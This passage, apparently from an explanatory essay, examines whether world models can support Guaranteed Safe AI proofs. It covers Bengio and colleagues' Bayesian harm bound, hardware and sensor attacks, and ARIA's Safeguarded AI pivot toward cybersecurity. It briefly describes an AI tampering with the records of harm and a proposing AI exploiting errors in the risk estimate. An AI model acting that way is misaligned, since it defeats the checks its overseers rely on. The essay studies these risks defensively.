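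In online discussions of the proposals, critics doubted that fundamental physics yields usable models of ordinary matter. Nobody designs a bridge or predicts in detail how water freezes by starting from quantum fields. Engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, fit them to measurements, and add generous margins for what the approximations leave out. One critic argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict the different kinds of ice.

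Defenders answered that physicists know what each approximation omits and why, and can calculate more exactly if they need to. They added that a proof doesn't require simulating the system. For example, a mass on a spring keeps the same total energy E, so its distance from its resting position can never exceed √(2E/k), where k is the spring's stiffness. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, it always stays within 20 cm. The critics replied that nobody should expect such a neat law for a brain or a large neural network.

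The two sides were partly talking about different things. The fundamental laws do seem to be known, at least for anything an engineer is likely to build. It is a further claim that engineers can use them to derive bounds for a particular machine. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among the unsolved problems, describing it as bounding the error when one treats a physical system as a computation.

Even a complete set of physical laws would leave out facts about particular places. The bound on the spring assumes that nobody pushes the mass, and no theory of matter specifies which objects are in front of a camera.

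### Putting the uncertainty into the guarantee

If the model may be wrong, engineers can try to account for that in the calculation. They often cannot give a single probability for an event, but can give a range. Suppose they know only that the car ahead brakes suddenly between one and ten times per 1,000 km, and that their own car fails to stop in at most 1 in 10,000 of those cases. By assuming ten sudden stops per 1,000 km, they can guarantee a rate of at most one collision per million kilometres.

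Mathematicians call this imprecise probability. Heitzig recommended worst-case reasoning of this kind for human behaviour and for unique events such as global catastrophes, where he distrusted ordinary probabilities. The method avoids false precision, but the range is still a claim about the world. If traffic changes and sudden braking becomes three times as common as the range's upper limit allows, the guarantee no longer applies.

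*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using data to determine which models of the world are plausible. Its system considers many models, or theories, at once, each of which assigns probabilities to what the system will observe and to whether an action will cause harm. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it to a posterior probability as observations arrive. Before allowing an action, it calculates the probability of harm under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

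The main result depends on how far the true theory can fall in the ranking. Its posterior probability goes up and down with the data, but Bengio and colleagues show that one divided by this probability never rises on average. They compare it to the price of a share that nobody expects to rise. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise one could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price. So, with a probability of at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never drops below a twentieth of its prior. In general, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δP*, where P* is the true theory's prior probability.

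The system then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. That combined figure is at most 1, so if α is smaller than δP*, the true theory is always kept, again with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It follows that

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm according to any theory that is kept

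for every action at every step. An example with five theories, each with a prior of 20%, shows what the bound costs:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.5% |
| C | 10% | 4% |
| D | 4% | 30% |
| E | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 2.7%. With α = 0.1, the system keeps A, B and C, and the bound is 4%. But this α gives a confidence of just under 50%. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With α = 0.009, the system keeps all five theories and the bound rises to 90%. The system would then refuse the action, even though most of the evidence suggests the action is fairly safe.

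Bengio and colleagues found the same tension in an experiment. A simulated agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options, seeking high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit causes an "explosion" that ends the game. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, the system rejected almost every action when α was very small, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, the system rejected few actions and explosions were common.

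The result also depends on P* being greater than zero, so the true theory must be among those the system considers. The experiment met this condition because the researchers drew the hidden string from the same 1,024 possibilities. Outside the experiment, this is the containment condition again, applied to a list of theories instead of a single model. If every theory on a runway system's list omits tape on the tarmac, the next steering command may still be safe according to the most pessimistic of them.

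A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but each theory then tends to have a smaller prior. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00000005, and the system has to take many implausible theories into account. Nobody knows the prior of an unidentified theory, so choosing α involves a guess. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution and the need for a complete true theory among their open problems, and suggest that bounds based on partial explanations might remove the need for a complete theory.

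Observations also cannot distinguish between some theories. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the system's records show harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. Bengio and colleagues hope to keep considering both theories, so that a system that counts tampering with the records as harm can refuse the first attempt to tamper.

They also ask how to stop the AI that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. The same concern applies to every world model, because a capable optimiser may seek out whatever the model omits.

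This approach is still an improvement on trusting a single model. It assumes that one of a thousand descriptions is right, which is easier to believe than that a particular one is, and new evidence automatically changes which descriptions count.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The objection is weakest against claims about computation, because designers build processors to follow a published set of rules, and other engineers can test whether they do. One exception is an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells, which the usual digital model does not allow. Attackers have used it to extract secret keys. But once researchers found the effect, they could describe it, measure it on real chips and include it in later models. A proof that a chip runs only approved programs could therefore be strong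 evidence about real chips, as the record of verified software suggests.

Engineered machines are harder, but the history is encouraging. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% fail per decade now that engineers have better theory. Bridge designers also control the shape and materials of what they model, though they have less control over what hits it. In 2024, a container ship that had lost power struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the bridge collapsed, killing six people.

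A proof about a machine may also fail to describe the physical device. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which a manufacturer hides an extra capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction slowly charges it until it gives an attacker access. They would like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack, but nobody can prove that a list of such attacks is complete. A realistic goal is a proof that covers a stated class of attacks, together with inspections of how the machine was made.

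The objection is much stronger when a camera views an open scene. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers may want to model sensors at level 5, the most rigorous grade. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that someone could hack a single video camera and alter its pictures, and they propose comparing several sensors and attaching cryptographic signatures to the data. A signature can establish that a picture came from a particular camera and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not what the picture means. The network still follows the tape when the image is signed, because the tape still looks like a centreline.

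Human behaviour is harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to describe it by a set of possible actions, without probabilities, and to require that the system is safe whatever people do within that set. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the model allows anyone to run at 3 m/s. The pedestrian could be in the car's path after 0.67 seconds, when the car has travelled 9.3 m. With braking of 7.93 m/s², the car needs 12.2 m to stop. If the pedestrian is 11 m ahead, the car can neither stop in time nor get past first, whatever its software does. The proof therefore fails for ordinary city driving unless the model assumes that people on the pavement usually stay there, an assumption that comes from observation and is sometimes false.

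Crowds can be easier to model than individuals. The electricity demand of a million homes is fairly predictable because individual choices average out, so a proof about a power grid may need to assume only a range for total demand. That range has to include the demand when many people do the same thing at once, such as switching on kettles at half-time in a cup final.

The objection defeats the claim that proof alone could make an AI safe in a city or in conversation with people, but Guaranteed Safe AI can still provide conditional guarantees. These can be very valuable where engineers design most of what the model describes. Hatfield-Dodds accepts something similar, and describes formal verification as an important part of a portfolio of methods.

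### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59m programme by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, which Dalrymple first directed, originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

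In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for this work to the tools, which help people and AI systems write models, specifications and proofs.

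The programme then also changed its applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on software-controlled physical systems and is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects instead. The first-round projects, including one on the supply of medicines, continue to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, names cybersecurity as the initial focus in the revised programme thesis (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026). Ammann attributes the changes since the original thesis to the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of timely international agreement on gatekeepers.

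ARIA's stated reasons for moving from physical systems to software do not amount to an admission that world models don't work. ARIA said its conviction in the vision was unchanged, and Dalrymple preferred information technology partly because results come faster there. The new thesis still includes plans to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

Ammann recognises that when proofs become easy to produce, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. The programme ends in late 2027. Its new money is going to cybersecurity, so it will probably produce less evidence than ARIA first planned about whether world models of physical systems can be good enough.
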